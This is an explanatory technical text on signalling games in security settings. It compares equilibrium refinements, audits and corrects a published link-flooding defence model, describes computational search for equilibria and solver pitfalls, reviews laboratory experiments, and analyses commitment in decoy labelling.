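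In Spence's job market with only 10% unproductive applicants, everyone earns 1.9 if nobody goes to school. An unproductive applicant who got 0.15 units of schooling would end up with at most 1.85, so the criterion requires employers to believe that anyone with that much schooling is productive and to pay them 2. A productive applicant would then get 1.925, which is more than 1.9, so the pooling equilibrium fails. The criterion selects the separating equilibrium, in which unproductive applicants get 1 and productive ones get 1.5. Both groups are much worse off than under pooling, and the result would be the same even if only one applicant in a million were unproductive.

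Stiglitz points out that others would respond to this deviation. If productive applicants get 0.15 units of schooling, employers will realise that anyone without schooling is unproductive and pay them 1. Unproductive applicants will then get 0.15 units too, since 1.85 is better than 1. With everyone at 0.15 units, employers will go back to paying 1.9, and a productive applicant will end up with 1.825, less than before the deviation. Applicants who foresee this would not deviate.

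The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion in the guard game. Suppose that both types hide, $k = 1$, and strong defenders start to show their guard. Hiding now reveals weakness, so the attacker attacks anyone who hides. Weak defenders then get 1 by hiding and 2 by showing a guard, so they show one too. Eventually everyone shows a guard, the attacker leaves, and strong defenders get 3, more than the 2 they started with. When $k$ is above 2, weak defenders keep hiding, and the process ends at the separating equilibrium, which also gives strong defenders 3. In both cases strong defenders still gain from deviating once everyone has adjusted, so Stiglitz's objection doesn't apply to the pool on hiding.

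### Comparing whole equilibria

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, argue that the logic of some refinements is faulty and propose undefeated equilibrium instead. The idea is that an unused message should have the meaning it has in some other equilibrium of the same game. To test an equilibrium:

1. Take an unused message and find another equilibrium in which some types send it.
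2. Check that all of those types do at least as well in the other equilibrium and that at least one does better.
3. If so, the receiver should believe that those types sent the message, in proportion to their prior probabilities. (A type that does equally well in both equilibria may get less weight.) If the original equilibrium rests on any other belief, it is defeated.

In the job market with 10% unproductive applicants, this reverses the intuitive criterion's result. In another equilibrium, everyone gets 0.05 units of schooling, for payoffs of 1.85 and 1.875. Both groups prefer this to the separating equilibrium, which is therefore defeated, while the pooling equilibrium without schooling is undefeated.

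In the guard game with $k \geq 2$, the undefeated equilibrium test gives the same result as the intuitive criterion. Only strong defenders show their guard in the separating equilibrium, and they prefer it to the pool on hiding, so that pool is defeated. With $k = 1$, the two tests disagree. The only equilibrium besides the pool on hiding is the pool on showing, where weak defenders are worse off, so step 2 fails and the pool on hiding survives. The pool on showing also survives, because strong defenders would be worse off if everyone hid.

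Whether the pool on hiding is reasonable at $k = 1$ therefore depends on whether weak defenders' preferences should count. Zeng's 2025 proposal, persuasiveness, lets types that prefer the original equilibrium change their minds once others have left it. If strong defenders switch to showing their guard, weak defenders who still hide are attacked and get 1, so they would rather join the pool on showing and get 2. If weak defenders start hiding, however, a strong defender who still shows a guard is recognised as strong and gets 3, and so has no reason to follow. Persuasiveness therefore selects the pool on showing, as the intuitive criterion does. In the job market with two types, it selects the pool without schooling if at most half of the applicants are unproductive, and separation otherwise.

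Comparing equilibria has its own drawback, since the comparisons can run in a circle. Zeng discusses a game with three types in which three equilibria beat one another in a cycle, and all three beat a fourth in which the types pool. That game has no undefeated equilibrium and no most persuasive one. Zeng suggests that players might then settle on the pooling equilibrium as the safe choice, but leaves open whether this holds in general.

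A change to the model can avoid off-path beliefs. Wolitzky presents work by Denti (2021) in which the receiver incurs a cost to observe the message. An attacker will not incur that cost to detect something that never happens, so it cannot credibly threaten to attack only after an unused message. In the guard game with $k = 1$, strong defenders then always show their guard. If the cost is small, a few weak defenders hide, just enough to make looking worthwhile for the attacker. Their number falls to zero as the cost does, so the limit is the pool on showing. This supports rejecting the pool on hiding without assuming what an attacker ought to believe, and the costly-observation assumption suits security, where reconnaissance takes time and effort.

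An analyst can also report every equilibrium without choosing among them. *A belief-based approach to signaling* (Koessler, Laclau and Tomala, 2025) describes geometrically all the payoffs that the sender's types can get in equilibrium, and applies this description to a class of intimidation games.

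## Auditing a claimed equilibrium by hand and by computer

Checking a claimed equilibrium is easier than finding one, because the strategies and beliefs are already given. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use three procedures to test whether every move is a best reply, whether beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and whether beliefs at points never reached in play are consistent with one another. A claimed equilibrium of a signalling game always passes the last test, because any belief after an unused message fits some ranking of which types were more likely to send it. An auditor therefore only needs to check best replies and Bayes' rule, where several kinds of mistake are possible.

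### A checklist

1. Write down a belief and a reply for every message, including messages that nobody sends. This catches pooling equilibria that come without off-path beliefs. The pooling theorems in *Deception by Design* are a good model, since each one gives the full range of beliefs about the unused label.
2. Compare each type's payoff from its own message with its payoff from every other message, and keep the receiver's replies fixed while doing so. This catches a deviation that the author checked for one type only.
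3. Recalculate the belief after each used message from the prior and the sender's strategy. This catches beliefs that don't follow Bayes' rule.
4. Put each break-even belief back into the receiver's payoffs, which should then be equal. This catches slips in algebra, such as the exchanged symbols in the detector paper.
5. Mark every tie, then change the tied payoffs slightly in each direction. This catches ties that the author has treated as strict preferences.
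6. Allow mixing wherever a player is indifferent. This catches incomplete lists of equilibria and false claims that none exists.
7. Make sure that the sender's behaviour, the beliefs and the replies all come from the same equilibrium. This catches advice stitched together from two.

A model of link-flooding attacks fails several of these checks, although most of its theorems are correct.

### The link-flooding game

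In *Strategic Defense against Stealthy Link Flooding Attacks*, Aydeger, Manshaei and colleagues (2019) study an attacker who wants to cut off part of a network by flooding a few of its links. The attacker's bots first send reconnaissance packets (probes) to learn the routes. The sender is either a bot or a legitimate user, and its message is either a probe or regular traffic. The defender sees the traffic but not the sender's type, and either keeps the routes or changes them, making the bot's information wrong.

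An attacker who knows the routes can cause $a$ units of packet loss, and rerouting with frequency $f$ cuts this to $a/f$. The attacker loses $b$ by running the bots. The defender gains $l$ by misleading a bot and loses $c$ by rerouting. If the sender is a legitimate user, rerouting also does harm $d$, because it gives the user false information that can interfere with troubleshooting. The payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first.

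| Sender and message | Defender reroutes | Defender keeps the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Bot probes | $a/f - b$, $\;l - a/f - c$ | $a - b$, $\;-a$ |
| Bot sends regular traffic | $-b$, $\;-c$ | $-b$, $\;0$ |
| User probes | $0$, $\;-d-c$ | $0$, $\;0$ |
| User sends regular traffic | $0$, $\;-d-c$ | $0$, $\;0$ |

Suppose the defender sees a probe and believes with probability $\mu$ that a bot sent it. Rerouting instead of keeping the routes gains $l - a/f - c + a$ if the sender is a bot and loses $d + c$ if it is a user. The two balance when

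$$\mu^* = \frac{d+c}{d + l + a\left(1-\frac1f\right)}.$$

Aydeger and colleagues print a different denominator, $d + a(1 + l - 1/f)$, in which $a$ multiplies $l$. They probably factored out $a$ incorrectly, because their own expressions for the two expected payoffs lead to the formula above.

With $d = 1$, $c = 1$, $l = 3$, $a = 2$ and $f = 2$, the correct threshold is $2/5 = 0.4$ and the printed one is $2/8 = 0.25$. A defender who uses the printed formula would reroute at a belief of 0.3, but rerouting is worth $0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 2 = -1.1$, while keeping the routes is worth $-0.6$.

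Substituting a belief back into the payoffs is the surest test, but multiplying every payoff by ten would also have exposed the error. This only changes the units, so the threshold should stay the same. The correct formula still gives 0.4, while the result of the printed formula drops from 0.25 to 0.03.

The other test is to set the belief to 1. In the separating equilibria, the defender knows that a prober is a bot, and Aydeger and colleagues correctly find that it should reroute only if $l$ is at least $l^* = a(1/f - 1) + c$. The threshold for uncertain beliefs should give the same answer when the belief is 1. With $c = 3$, $l = 1.5$ and the other values as before, $l^*$ is 2, so the defender should keep the routes even when certain of facing a bot. But the printed threshold is 0.8, so the defender would reroute at any belief above 80%. The correct formula gives 1.14, which no belief can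 reach.

The two formulas agree when $a = 1$. When $a$ is larger, the printed threshold is too low, so the defender reroutes too readily. With $a = 4$ and the other values from the first example, the correct threshold is about 0.33 and the printed one is about 0.13.

Aydeger, Manshaei and colleagues published a journal version with the same title about a year later (2021). Readers can quickly check the formula in either version against the example above, where it must return 0.4 if correct.

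### A user who is always indifferent

A legitimate user gets 0 in all four cells of the table, so it is indifferent between the two messages whatever the defender does. A bot always prefers to probe, which earns it $a$ or $a/f$ more than regular traffic. The defender never reroutes after regular traffic, because that would only lower its payoff.

The payoffs leave only the share $x$ of users who probe undetermined. After a probe, the belief that the sender is a bot is $p/(p + (1-p)x)$, where $p$ is the prior probability of a bot. With $p = 0.2$ and the first set of values, every row of this table is an equilibrium.

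| Share of users who probe | Belief that a prober is a bot | Defender's reply to a probe | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (pooling) | 0.20 | keeps the routes | −0.4 |
| 60% | 0.29 | keeps the routes | −0.4 |
| 37.5% | 0.40 | either | −0.4 |
| 10% | 0.71 | reroutes | 0.04 |
| 0% (separating) | 1 | reroutes | 0.2 |

Aydeger and colleagues prove that a pooling equilibrium on probing exists for every prior, and that separating equilibria exist too. Both claims are true, but only because of the tie. If probing took users even slight effort, none would probe and only the separating equilibrium would remain. If users gained even slightly from probing, whatever the reply, all would probe and only the pooling equilibrium would remain. The paper's list of "all possible" equilibria also leaves out the rows in between, because it covers only cases where all users behave alike.

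A more natural model would give the user a stake, since the original payoffs put the harm from false routing information on the defender alone. Suppose a user gains 1 from a correct answer to a probe and loses 1 from a false one. At $p = 0.2$, pooling is an equilibrium because the defender keeps the routes and users benefit from probing. Separation is also an equilibrium, because the defender reroutes and users do better not to probe. In a third equilibrium, 37.5% of users probe and the defender reroutes half the time. At $p = 0.5$, the defender reroutes after every probe, so users stop probing and separation is the only equilibrium. Under the original payoffs, users still probe in a pooling equilibrium at $p = 0.5$, even though every answer is false.

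Ties also affect whether players could learn an equilibrium. An equilibrium is strict if every type has a single best message and the receiver has a single best reply to each message. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran standard learning algorithms on small signalling games. The algorithms reliably settled on the strict equilibrium when a game had only one, but had trouble with non-strict ones. In games whose only equilibrium was semi-separating, three of the four algorithms failed and the fourth succeeded only some of the time. They also prove that, when every message is on-path, an equilibrium is stable in a sense that guarantees learning from nearby starting points if and only if it is strict.

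No equilibrium of the original link-flooding game is strict, but adding the user's stake makes both the pooling and the separating equilibrium at $p = 0.2$ strict. A tie isn't always a flaw. When decoys mix between displays in the decoy game, the attacker's rate makes them indifferent, and if the payoffs change slightly, the rate adjusts to preserve the tie. The user's tie in the link-flooding game comes from the payoffs alone, so a small change to them removes it.

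### A score in place of a belief

In the equilibrium analysis, $p$ is the prior probability of a bot. In the defence that Aydeger and colleagues build on that analysis, the defender instead keeps a running score for each client. The score starts at 0 and, after each packet, becomes a weighted average of its old value, the average score of all clients and a value for the latest packet, with suggested weights of 90%, 9% and 1%.

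The weighted average differs from Bayes' rule, which can never raise a belief that starts at 0. The two also react to evidence at very different speeds. Suppose that 1% of clients are bots, that bots probe with 90% of their packets and that users probe with 10% of theirs. Bayes' rule raises the belief about a client from 1% to 8% after one probe, 45% after two and 88% after three. If a probe counts as 1 and the other clients' scores are still near 0, the weighted average gives about 1%, 2% and 3% after the same probes.

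The score doesn't converge to the Bayesian posterior in the long run either. Suppose a share $s$ of clients are bots that always probe, users never probe, and all scores update equally often. The average score tends to $s$, so a bot's score tends to $0.1 + 0.9s$ and a user's to $0.9s$. With 20% bots, the scores settle at 0.28 and 0.18. Bayes' rule would give 1 and 0, because a probe proves that the sender is a bot.

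A score like this may still be useful for ranking clients by suspicion, but nothing justifies comparing it with $\mu^*$, which is a threshold for probabilities. In the example, a defender who did so would never reroute with the correct threshold of 0.4, but would reroute against the bots with the mistaken threshold of 0.25. The mistaken threshold gives the defender a better result only because it happens to offset the error of treating the score as a probability.

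### Advice from two equilibria

The defence algorithm takes its belief test from the pooling equilibria, in which users also probe and the defender's reply depends on how common bots are. It takes its test of whether $l \ge l^*$ from the separating equilibria, in which only bots probe. When $l \ge l^*$, the defender reroutes after every probe.

Rerouting after every probe is the right reply if only bots probe, but the algorithm doesn't check that they do. With 20% bots, this reply gives the defender 0.2 if users don't probe and $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 2 = -1.4$ if they all do. Keeping the routes would give −0.4 in the second case.

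The belief test then serves no purpose. The condition $l \ge l^*$ holds exactly when the correct threshold is at most 1. When it holds, the algorithm reroutes without checking the belief, and when it fails, no belief is high enough to justify rerouting. A consistent rule would start from an estimate of the share of users who probe, calculate the belief by Bayes' rule and compare it with $\mu^*$. With 20% bots and the first set of values, the defender should reroute only if fewer than 37.5% of users probe.

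### Searching every plan by computer

A short program can find every equilibrium in which no type mixes in a finite signalling game. It goes through all $M^T$ ways of assigning one of $M$ messages to each of $T$ types, and for each one it repeats the steps that the earlier sections did by hand.

```
for each plan s that assigns a message to every type:

    for each message m that s uses:
        belief[m] = Bayes' rule applied to the prior and s
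        reply[m]  = the receiver's best reply at belief[m]

    for each type t:
        U[t] = t's payoff from message s[t] and reply[s[t]]

    if any type t would get more than U[t] from another used message:
        reject s and go to the next plan

    for each unused message m:
        for each non-empty set S of replies:
            (a) find the beliefs at which every reply in S is best
            (b) find the probabilities on S that give no type t
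                more than U[t]
            if (a) and (b) both have solutions, store them for m
        if nothing is stored for m:
            reject s and go to the next plan

    report s, belief, reply and everything stored
```

Steps (a) and (b) are sets of linear inequalities, which any linear-programming routine can solve. The two steps can run separately because the belief and the reply affect each other only through the set $S$. With two replies there are three sets to try (attack, leave, or a mixture of the two). These are the three rows of the table for the pool on "looks real" with 30% decoys. With three replies there are seven sets.

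The program as written assumes that the receiver has one best reply to each used message. If two replies tie, the payoffs `U[t]` depend on how the receiver mixes them. The inequalities for all the messages must then go into one linear program, with the reply probabilities as unknowns. Picking the first of the tied replies is the error in item 6 of the checklist.

The table gives the number of plans. The last four columns assume as many messages as types.

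| Types | Plans with 2 messages | Plans | Separating | Pooling | Searches over unused messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 | 120 | 5 | 5,120 |

With five types, 3,000 of the 3,125 plans are neither separating nor pooling, because some types share a message and others don't. An analyst who tests only the two textbook patterns would skip nearly all the plans. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of searches, since the program rejects many plans before it reaches the unused messages. An ordinary computer can easily solve even 5,120 small linear problems.

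It often helps to start by removing plans that cannot be part of an equilibrium. In the link-flooding game, a bot always does better by probing, so the two of the four plans in which it doesn't probe can be removed. For the other two, the program has to report that the user is indifferent, or both will look like equilibria in which the user strictly prefers its action.

Finding equilibria in which types mix takes a larger search. The program assigns each type a set of messages instead of a single one, and requires the type to be indifferent among them. This gives $(2^M - 1)^T$ combinations, which is 9 for two types and two messages, 343 for three of each, and about 28.6 million for five of each. The program must combine each of these with a set of replies to every message. With two possible replies, there are 81 cases for two types and about seven billion for five. Each case is still linear,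 because the sender's mixing probabilities appear only in the receiver's conditions and the receiver's appear only in the sender's. However, checking every case becomes impractical past three or four types.

### What a solver returns

Gambit is a widely used program that computes Nash equilibria from a game tree. *Deception by Design* uses it for its simulations. Gambit outputs a list of probabilities, one for each choice a player might face, and reading that output as a list of perfect Bayesian equilibria can lead to errors in a few ways.

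Nash equilibrium doesn't require the defender's reply to be optimal after a message that nobody sends. In the link-flooding game with 20% bots, one Nash equilibrium has every sender probing, the defender keeping the routes after a probe, and the defender rerouting after regular traffic. No sender gains by switching to regular traffic, so the defender never has to reroute. But after regular traffic, rerouting gives the defender a lower payoff than keeping the routes under every belief, so this is not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A router configured with the solver's plan would disrupt ordinary users as soon as some of them sent regular traffic.

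When the receiver has only two replies, the missing test is easy, because a reply to an unused message fails only if it is worse than the other reply against every type. Neither attacking nor leaving is worse against every type in the decoy game or the guard game, so every Nash equilibrium of those games passes. With three or more replies, a mixture can fail even though each reply in it is best under some belief. For example, if the attacker can also run a cheap test, no single belief justifies mixing between a blind attack and leaving. Step (a) of the program catches such cases.

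Solvers also tend to return single points from a family of equilibria. In the guard game with 90% strong defenders and $k = 1$, the attacker may attack after the unused message with any probability from 1/2 to 1. One of Gambit's methods lists the extreme points of the set of Nash equilibria, so it returns four results for two patterns of behaviour. The two results for each pool differ only in how the attacker would respond to the unused message. In the decoy game with 30% decoys, the same method gives attack rates of 0.5 and 0.8 for the unused display, and a careless reader might mistake either one for a prediction.

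Other methods return only one equilibrium, which may not be the relevant one. For instance, Gambit can follow a path of noisy play, in which every move has positive probability, as the noise shrinks. The limit of that path is a sequential equilibrium, so it needs no extra test, but this method gives no information about the game's other equilibria.

### Newer methods for computing beliefs as well

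Several recent papers compute beliefs together with strategies. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) expresses all the conditions for a sequential equilibrium as one finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities. The solutions are exactly the game's sequential equilibria, which in a signalling game are the same as the perfect Bayesian equilibria. A general method for polynomial inequalities solves the system exactly and can describe a whole family of equilibria, such as those with any attack rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The computation grows very quickly with the number of unknowns, so this approach suits small games, such as most of those in the security literature.

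According to *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025), Kreps and Wilson's definition gives little explicit help in verifying a given equilibrium, because it includes no method for constructing the required sequence of strategies. Signalling games don't have this difficulty, since every off-path belief results from some ratio of mistakes between the types.

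Konicki and colleagues aim at much larger games. They adapt a method from computer poker, in which a program plays against itself many times and shifts towards moves that would have done better. Their version also updates a set of beliefs after each round. They prove that it converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The decoy game isn't one of these, because disguise lowers the defender's payoff without raising the attacker's.

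For other games the evidence is experimental. Konicki and colleagues ran the method on about 2,000 games with payoffs in the tens. After 5,000 rounds, the most a player could gain by changing one move averaged about 0.01. Even an error this small can matter near a threshold. In the decoy game with free labels, an attacker facing 40.52% decoys gains less than 0.01 by attacking a machine instead of leaving it. A solver with that tolerance could report either reply, and the defender's payoff differs by about 4.5 between the two.

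The method's off-path beliefs also need care. The final strategy averages all rounds, including the first, in which every move is equally likely. Every message therefore keeps a small probability, and Bayes' rule gives a belief even after a message that players have abandoned. That belief reflects how quickly each type stopped sending the message during the computation. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief, but it isn't based on any argument about which type would really deviate.

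### Turning a description into solver input

Before a solver can run, someone has to write the game as a tree, with the right payoffs at the ends and the receiver unable to tell the types apart. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes GameInterpreter, which uses a language model to build this tree from a description in ordinary words. The model writes code for Gambit's Python interface, and Gambit then computes Nash equilibria. The researchers released the game files from their experiments, including the invalid ones.

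The solver will reject an invalid file, but it will accept a valid file for the wrong game, so that error is harder to notice. A reader could make it by copying the payoffs from one sentence in the link-flooding paper. There, Aydeger and colleagues swap the two players' payoffs for a bot's probe that the defender ignores, giving the bot $-a$ and the defender $a - b$. Their proofs use the correct order.

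Suppose a person or a program copied that sentence literally, with the earlier values and $b = 0.5$. A bot would get −2 from an ignored probe and −0.5 from regular traffic. The defender would get 1.5 by ignoring a bot's probe and 1 by rerouting, so it would never reroute. The solver would correctly find that bots send only regular traffic and that the network needs no defence.

Item 2 of the checklist would not catch this, because no type gains by deviating in the game as entered. The auditor can catch it by reading the payoffs at the end of each branch aloud as a story. Here the story would be that an attacker who learns the routes without interference ends up worse off, and that the defender is pleased.

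## Do people play these equilibria, and what would commitment change

An equilibrium can pass every check and still predict play poorly, because the definition assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy. Economists have tested this by paying people to play small signalling games. Most of these games involve workers and employers, or abstract labels, but some have the same structure as the guard game.

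### How often people reach the refined equilibrium

In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1990), Banks, Camerer and Porter ran 13 sessions with students from three American universities and staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each period, six people formed three random, anonymous pairs. The sender learned which of two equally likely types it was and chose one of three messages, and the receiver then chose one of three replies. Everyone saw the same payoff tables, and a game usually lasted ten periods. Each payoff point was worth 25 cents, and people earned about $20 on average.

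About 70% of the outcomes matched some Nash equilibrium. Six of the games had two pooling equilibria, only one of which passed a particular test. The table shows what happened in periods 6 to 10 of those games.

| Test that only one pool passed | Outcomes in the pool that passed | Outcomes in the pool that failed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
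| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity (a close relative of D1) | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

(Stability, the strictest test, requires an equilibrium close to the proposed one for every pattern of small mistakes.)

Banks and colleagues warn against concluding that people follow the tests as far as divinity and no further. An equilibrium that passes a strict test also passes the looser ones, and in all six games the pool in the first column is the stable one. Stability therefore makes a prediction in every row, and its success rate ranges from 20% to 73%, so the game mattered more than the test.

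More practice helped in only some games. One group played the intuitive-criterion game for 20 periods, and every outcome in the last ten matched the pooling equilibrium that passes the criterion. In the game for universal divinity, the pooling equilibrium that fails the test was still more common after 20 periods, by 47% to 23%.

Most of the departures came from senders, who separated more than the theory predicted. In the intuitive-criterion game, 90% of one type sent the message of the surviving pooling equilibrium, but only 50% of the other type did. Senders tended to choose the message whose equilibrium gave their own type a higher payoff. Banks and colleagues tested simple rules for the senders' choices, such as maximising the worst possible payoff or treating all replies as equally likely. No single rule explained the choices well, although senders chose a message more than 80% of the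 time when all the rules favoured it. Receivers rarely chose a reply that was worse than another whatever the sender's type, and mostly gave the equilibrium reply to an equilibrium message.

### How the first rounds decide the outcome

A 1992 experiment by Brandts and Holt shows why the same test can succeed in one game and fail in another. The payoffs and counts come from Suehiro (2007), *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化*, a Japanese review of signalling experiments. Two thirds of workers are able and the rest are less able. Each worker chooses whether to get schooling, and an employer who sees only that choice assigns a managerial or a simple job. In one version the payoffs are as follows, with the worker's first.

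| Worker | Managerial job | Simple job |
|---|---|---|
| Able, schooled | 140, 125 | 60, 75 |
| Able, unschooled | 120, 125 | 20, 75 |
| Less able, schooled | 100, 75 | 20, 125 |
| Less able, unschooled | 140, 75 | 60, 125 |

This game is close to the guard game with different names. Able workers correspond to strong defenders, schooling to a visible guard, and the simple job to an attack. Workers can pool on schooling or on no schooling. Only the pool on schooling passes the intuitive criterion, because less able workers get 140 in the pool without schooling and could get at most 100 by going to school.

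People played with randomly changing partners. In the first four rounds, all 40 able workers got schooling and 19 of the 24 less able ones did not. Employers gave the managerial job to 44 of the 45 schooled workers and the simple job to 14 of the 19 unschooled ones. Less able workers then began to get schooling too, and play settled on the pooling equilibrium that the intuitive criterion selects.

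In another version, Brandts and Holt changed the payoffs but kept the same two pooling equilibria, and the same one passed the intuitive criterion. Able workers who chose schooling now got 190 with the managerial job and 10 with the simple one, and less able workers faced the same gamble if they skipped schooling. In the first six rounds, 31 of 51 able workers avoided schooling and 11 of 21 less able workers chose it. Employers gave the managerial job to 35 of the 41 unschooled workers. Less able workers also learned to avoid schooling, and in rounds 7 to 12 more than two thirds of all outcomes were unschooled workers in managerial jobs, which is the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion rejects.

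The same explanation fits both versions. Suppose inexperienced workers think the two jobs are equally likely whatever they do. In the first version, an able worker expects 100 with schooling and 70 without, while a less able worker expects 60 with schooling and 100 without. At first, then, only the able workers choose schooling. Employers learn which type sends each message, and the less able workers start to copy the able ones, so both types pool on schooling. In the second version, a less able worker expects 130 with schooling and 100 without, so at first the less able workers choose schooling and the able ones don't, and the types later pool on no schooling.

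In the guard game with $k = 1$, this process selects the same pool as the intuitive criterion. If defenders think an attack is as likely as not, a strong defender expects 2 from showing a guard and 1 from hiding it, while a weak defender expects 1 from showing and 2 from hiding. Strong defenders would start by showing their guards, and weak ones would learn to imitate them. The process could lead to the pool on hiding if showing a guard were risky for strong defenders, for instance because visible monitoring revealed the sensors' locations to a determined attacker.

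Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, found the same in further games, where changing the payoffs without changing the equilibria still affected how players adjusted and which equilibrium they reached. Anderson and Camerer (2000), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*, fitted several learning models to Brandts and Holt's data. They report that the account above correctly predicts the direction of switching but not its speed, and that models of gradual learning predict the speed better.

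Suehiro argues that these results don't refute the intuitive criterion, which concerns what would happen if both players already expected a particular pool. In the second version, the belief that supported the pool came from employers' memories of earlier rounds, which the criterion doesn't cover. In the first six rounds, 11 of the 31 schooled workers (35%) were less able. In the last six, 9 of 16 were (56%), which is above the 50% at which an employer should prefer the simple job. This defence is sound, but it means that the criterion alone isn't enough to predict what inexperienced players will do.

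### Games with many messages take longer

Cooper, Garvin and Kagel studied a game in which an established firm has low or high costs and chooses one of seven prices, and a rival then decides whether to enter the market. Both types of firm want the rival to stay out, just as both types in the guard game want to avoid an attack. By Suehiro's count, the game has five pooling and two separating equilibria, and three of the seven pass the intuitive criterion.

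Groups of 12 played 36 rounds, and some groups returned for 36 more. High-cost and low-cost firms again began with different prices, each choosing the best price for a 50% chance of entry. High-cost firms then moved to the price low-cost firms preferred, which produced one of the three pooling equilibria that pass the criterion. This pattern took about 48 rounds to become clear.

In another treatment, the experimenters changed the rival's payoffs so that no pooling equilibrium existed. High-cost firms still moved to the low-cost firms' favourite price at first. Rivals responded by entering more often at that price, so low-cost firms had to cut their price further to stand out. Play moved towards the separating equilibrium that passes the criterion but did not fully reach it. In the last 12 of 72 rounds, low-cost firms chose their separating price 81% of the time, and high-cost firms chose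 theirs 50% of the time.

People can reach equilibrium much faster in simple games. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund tested a game about contributing to a shared project, in which the first player knows whether the project's value is low, medium or high. In the only equilibrium, that player contributes if the value is medium or high, and the second player does the same as the first. A first player who expected the second to choose at random would not contribute at the medium value. Yet 75% of first players with that value contributed in the first round, and 69% of the second players who saw a contribution followed it. With only two messages and one equilibrium, people seem to have worked out the signal's effect without trial and error.

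### What long-run learning selects

Theorists have also studied where learning would lead if it lasted much longer than an experiment can. Fudenberg and He's *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* models large populations of senders and receivers who meet at random. New senders don't know how receivers will reply, so they sometimes send unusual messages to find out. Types that stand to gain more from a message try it more often, and receivers learn from those trials.

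Fudenberg and He call type $t'$ more compatible with message $m$ than type $t''$ if, for every way the receiver might behave, $t'$ strictly prefers $m$ whenever $t''$ is at least willing to send it. In that case, after an unused message $m$, the odds of $t''$ against $t'$ must be no higher than the prior odds. Their result holds in the limit where senders live very long and are very patient. It also depends on what senders know about the receiver's payoffs, because a sender who doesn't know them might experiment in the hope of a reply that no sensible receiver would give.

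In the guard game with $k = 1$, showing a guard instead of hiding it is always worth 2 more to a strong defender than to a weak one, so strong defenders are more compatible with showing. If 90% of defenders are strong, the attacker can assign a probability of at most 10% to a visible guard belonging to a weak defender. The attacker then leaves, and the equilibrium in which both types hide their guards fails.

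The criterion does not help in the decoy game with disguise costs of 5.5 and 1. As under D1, each type is tempted to look like a decoy in some cases where the other is not, so the attacker's belief about that display remains unrestricted.

Xu and colleagues prove a sharper result for their honeypot game, where $\gamma$ is again the fixed probability that a normal machine looks busy. Each side plays the best reply to the other's average past behaviour, a rule known as fictitious play. The attacker can't see which machines are honeypots, but it knows $\gamma$ and the share of honeypots $p$. If a fraction $P$ of all machines has looked busy so far, it estimates that honeypots look busy with probability

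$$\hat d = \gamma + \frac{P - \gamma}{p}.$$

The average behaviour of both sides converges to the equilibrium if $p$ is near the defender's best value but not exactly at a point where the attacker's plans tie. The proof also excludes one value of $\gamma$, 0.25 with the payoffs used in the simulations. It relies on a known theorem that fictitious play converges in any game without such ties in which one player has only two plans. Here the honeypots have two plans (busy or quiet) and the attacker has four. If normal machines could also choose, the defender would have four plans and the theorem would not apply.

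In this model, learning leads to the only equilibrium that exists for the given share of honeypots. The defender benefits because it chose that share, not because learning favours it. Play converges only as an average over the whole history. In any single round, each side makes a definite choice, so an opponent who looked for streaks might be able to exploit them.

The process is slow and needs accurate knowledge. In a simulation with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 28.9% honeypots, the attack rates took about 10,000 rounds to settle, whereas the laboratory subjects played between 8 and 72 rounds. In that equilibrium, 35% of honeypots look busy. An attacker who wrongly thought that $\gamma$ was 0.6 would see the same machines but estimate that only about 10% of honeypots look busy, and would therefore attack every busy machine instead of 80% of them.

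### A labelling rule that binds the defender

So far, the defender has been free to choose whatever message is best given how the attacker will reply. Under commitment, the defender fixes a rule for labelling its machines in advance, the attacker knows the rule, and the defender can't depart from it afterwards. Economists call this setting Bayesian persuasion.

In the decoy game with free labels and a network of 70 real machines and 30 decoys, when there is no commitment, the attacker attacks everything and the defender's average payoff is −5.5.

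Now suppose the defender can commit. The attacker leaves a group of machines alone if it contains at least 15 decoys for every 22 real machines. (At exactly that ratio the attacker is indifferent, and the calculation assumes that it leaves.) The 30 decoys can therefore shelter up to $30 \times 22/15 = 44$ real machines, which is about 63% of them. The defender puts label A on these 44 real machines and all 30 decoys, and label B on the other 26 real machines. The attacker leaves everything with label A and attacks everything with label B, so the defender's average payoff is

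$$\frac{44 \times 1 + 30 \times 0 + 26 \times (-10)}{100} = -2.16.$$

No other rule does better. Moving a decoy to label B would gain the defender 5 from an attack, but it would leave $22/15$ real machines unprotected, a loss of $11 \times 22/15$, or about 16.

The attacker gets $26 \times 15/100 = 3.9$, the same as without commitment. For any share of decoys $d$ below 15/37, commitment raises the defender's payoff from $-10 + 15d$ to about $-10 + 26.1d$.

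| Share of decoys | Defender without commitment | Defender with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.5 | −7.39 |
| 20% | −7 | −4.77 |
| 30% | −5.5 | −2.16 |
| 40% | −4 | 0.45 |
| 41% | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Commitment removes the jump at 40.5%, because a defender that commits can protect most of its real machines even with slightly too few decoys. Above 40.5%, the attacker leaves every machine alone without commitment, so committing adds nothing.

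The rule is not an equilibrium without commitment, since both types would break it.

| Machines | Payoff under the rule | Payoff with the other label |
|---|---|---|
| 44 real, label A | 1 | −10 |
| 26 real, label B | −10 | 1 |
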